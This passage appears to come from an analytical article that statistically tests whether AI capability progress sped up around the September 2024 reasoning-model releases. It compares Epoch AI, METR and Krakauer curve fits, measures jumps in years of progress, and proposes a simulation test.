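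The broad conclusions held for all four preparations, but Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate because several accelerating curves fit any one measure almost as well. It also warns that the three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for training because answers are easy to check automatically. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

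Epoch AI repeated the two-line fit on the September 2026 table and got the rates of 14 and 6 points a year. On 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points.

### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning model

The fitted bend is in April 2024, five months too early if reasoning models caused the speed-up, and even the latest date in its 90% interval is 24 days before o1-mini. This isn't a serious objection to the usual explanation, because the two halves of a bent line have to meet, so the line can't jump. If the level jumps in September 2024 and the slope also gets steeper, a bent line has to start climbing early to reach the higher level in time.

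The two separate lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024. Going back in time, that gap closes by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024 (own arithmetic). A jump in September would therefore produce a bend in the spring of 2024. The Gemini 1.5 Pro score that the same dataset seems to date four months too early probably also pulls the bend earlier.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't show that reasoning models were the cause. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power used for each answer.

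### How much depends on GPT-4

The next table shows four curves fitted to the 18 records in the September 2026 table. The typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between the curve and the records, and the last column gives the AIC with its small-sample correction (own calculations).

| Curve | Typical miss, points | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.0 | 47.8 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.2 | 39.9 |
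| Bent line | 1.3 | 24.7 |
| Two separate lines, split at o1-mini | 1.0 | 20.9 |

The separate lines fit clearly better, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. We can't determine the date of the bend in the bent line from these records, because any date between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fits equally well. For any date in that range, GPT-4 is the only record before the bend, and a line can always pass through one point.

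Without GPT-4, the case for a break in September 2024 disappears. A single straight line rising 15.8 points a year misses the other 17 records by only 1.3 points, and its corrected AIC is 18.0, compared with 17.9 for two separate lines (own calculations). So the records can be read in two ways. Either progress was slow until reasoning models arrived and then jumped, or the frontier has risen at one fast rate since early 2024 and GPT-4 was well above that trend when it came out.

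Models that set no overall record help to choose between these readings. If everything had been rising at 15.8 points a year, a leading model of February 2025 should have scored about 142.6. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored five points lower. That favours a change tied to reasoning models, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because by then the laboratories may have been putting their main effort into reasoning models.

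*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's task results using four curves for the growth of ability. One gives steady doubling, two usually accelerate and one levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ. Steady doubling puts a one-month horizon at about September 2028, and a quadratic curve puts it at about November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, and the levelling-off curve almost never gets there. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed the starting guess about when that would be.

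METR is more confident about rejecting some trend shapes. When it compared curves on models up to March 2025, it found evidence against both a hyperbola and a straight line. METR also advises against fitting an S-curve before growth has visibly slowed, because tiny changes in the data then produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Krakauer's fits to single benchmarks

Krakauer had the same shortage of points on individual tests. For each of five benchmarks, he fitted a logistic curve (a symmetrical S), a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line to the record line. The table lists his AIC values, and the lowest in each row marks the preferred fit.

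| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the best and worst curves differ by at most 2.3 in AIC, too little to tell from the records whether scores were approaching a ceiling. On GSM8K, the gap between the straight line and the logistic curve corresponds to odds of only 1.5 to 1 (own arithmetic). A straight line is clearly better for MATH and an S-curve is clearly better for GPQA Diamond, at least by plain AIC.

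But each S-curve has four parameters, and GPQA Diamond has only eight records. The small-sample correction adds 30 to the score of a four-parameter curve and 6 to that of a straight line, which is more than enough to make the straight line win (own arithmetic). The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, though, because no model can score more than 100%. Krakauer describes his results as provisional because the sample is small.

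### The September 2024 step in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research project that has studied sudden advances in the history of technology, measures a jump by the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to cover the same distance. This puts jumps on different scales into the same unit, but the result depends on the earlier rate.

The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini was 6.64 points. The table shows how long that gain would have taken at three estimates of the earlier rate (our calculations). The last column subtracts the 84 days between the two records, because some progress was expected in that time anyway.

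| Earlier rate, points a year | Where it comes from | Years of progress | After subtracting the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Record line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 8.3 | Epoch AI's slope before the bend | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The lowest rate starts from GPT-4, which was far ahead of the field, so it understates how fast the frontier was moving over a longer period. Nobody could have calculated the middle rate when o1-mini came out, because half of the ten models used for it were released later. The highest rate depends on the uncertain scores from before 2023. Its dataset also has a smaller step to o1-mini, 4.1 points, which would be about half a year of progress (own arithmetic).

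The size of the step is also uncertain. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 132.97 to 138.02, so the step could be anything from 3 to 8 points. At 6 points a year, that is 0.5 to 1.3 years of progress, so o1-mini arrived roughly a year early, give or take several months.

METR's record horizon rose by a quarter of a doubling that day. At one doubling every 196 days, that is about 49 days of progress, less than the 84 days since the previous record (own arithmetic), although the horizons are too uncertain to rule out a moderate jump.

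The September 2024 step on the ECI is unusual because o1 added another 6.03 points in December. The two steps raised the record by 12.67 points in 180 days, about two years of progress at 6 points a year (own arithmetic).

### The summer of 2026

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 on 9 June 2026, and no model beat it for 84 days. By 1 September the record was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's trend line, and a reader of the chart might have concluded that progress was slowing.

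Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. They scored 164 and 166 in Lee's analysis. If Claude Fable 5's score in that edition was still close to 162.5, the record line rose twice in three days, by about 3.5 points in total. Measured from June, that is a rate of about 15 points a year (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI fitted its trend to records up to 9 June and extended it to 3 September, which gives a value of 165.3 with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Both new models scored inside the interval, one slightly below the trend line and one slightly above it, and would still be inside it if they had scored a point higher. The summer's scores therefore give no reason to think that the trend changed.

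The interval applies to the score of the next record-setting model, so a plateau can't fall outside it, though it can still become suspicious. From about 17 September, the bottom of the interval was above 162.48, so a model that only just beat Claude Fable 5 would have fallen below the interval.

Whether the summer looked like a slowdown at all also depended on how the data were prepared:

- With records only, the plateau adds no points, and the slope since o1-mini stays at 14.2 points a year.
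- With daily max, the 84 flat days lower the slope from 14.7 to 14.5 (own calculations).
- With named releases, the summer would probably contribute GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were each about 2.1 points below the trend when they came out.

### A test for a real jump

Fitting curves shows which description matches the records best. It doesn't show how often a steady trend would produce a step as large as the one in September 2024. A simulation can answer that more directly:

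1. Assume that ability rose at one constant rate over the whole period, for example 14 points a year.
2. Give every leading model in the table a simulated score on its real release date. The score is the trend value plus a random amount for differences between models and for measurement error.
3. Draw the record line from the simulated scores and note its tallest step.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the tallest step is at least 6.64 points.

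The simulations use the real release dates, including the long gaps and busy weeks, so a step that comes only from a long wait would appear in them too. The count has to use the tallest step anywhere on each simulated line. September 2024 was chosen because its step was tall, so counting only simulated steps on that date would make the result look far more surprising than it is.

The drift model with Gumbel scatter gives a rough idea of the outcome without a simulation, although it spaces the releases evenly. The next table uses Gouet and colleagues' formula for step sizes, with 14 points a year, 17 steps, and a release rate set so that the average step is about 2.15 points, as on the real line since o1-mini. The last column treats neighbouring steps as independent, which probably makes its figures too high (own arithmetic).

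| Scatter β, points | Releases a year | Chance of a step of at least 6.64 | Chance of two steps in a row above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50 | 51% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 12 | 36% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 8% | 0.2% |

The result depends heavily on the scatter, and the evidence about scatter is mixed. The records since o1-mini lie close to their fitted line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which implies a β of about 0.9. But 3 of the 13 plateaus since o1-mini, including the one in the summer of 2026, lasted at least 84 days. Under the model, 20% of plateaus would last that long if β is 2, but only 3% would if β is 0.9 (own arithmetic).

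The step to o1-mini alone is not convincing evidence of a break, since a steady trend might produce a step that tall about half the time. Two such steps in a row are much harder to explain by chance under any of these assumptions.

If o1-mini had been only a lucky release on an unchanged trend, its record should have stood until the old trend caught up, which at the non-reasoning rate would have been about the end of April 2025. Instead, o1 beat the record after 96 days, and by June 2026 the record line was almost 19 points above where the old trend would have been (own arithmetic).
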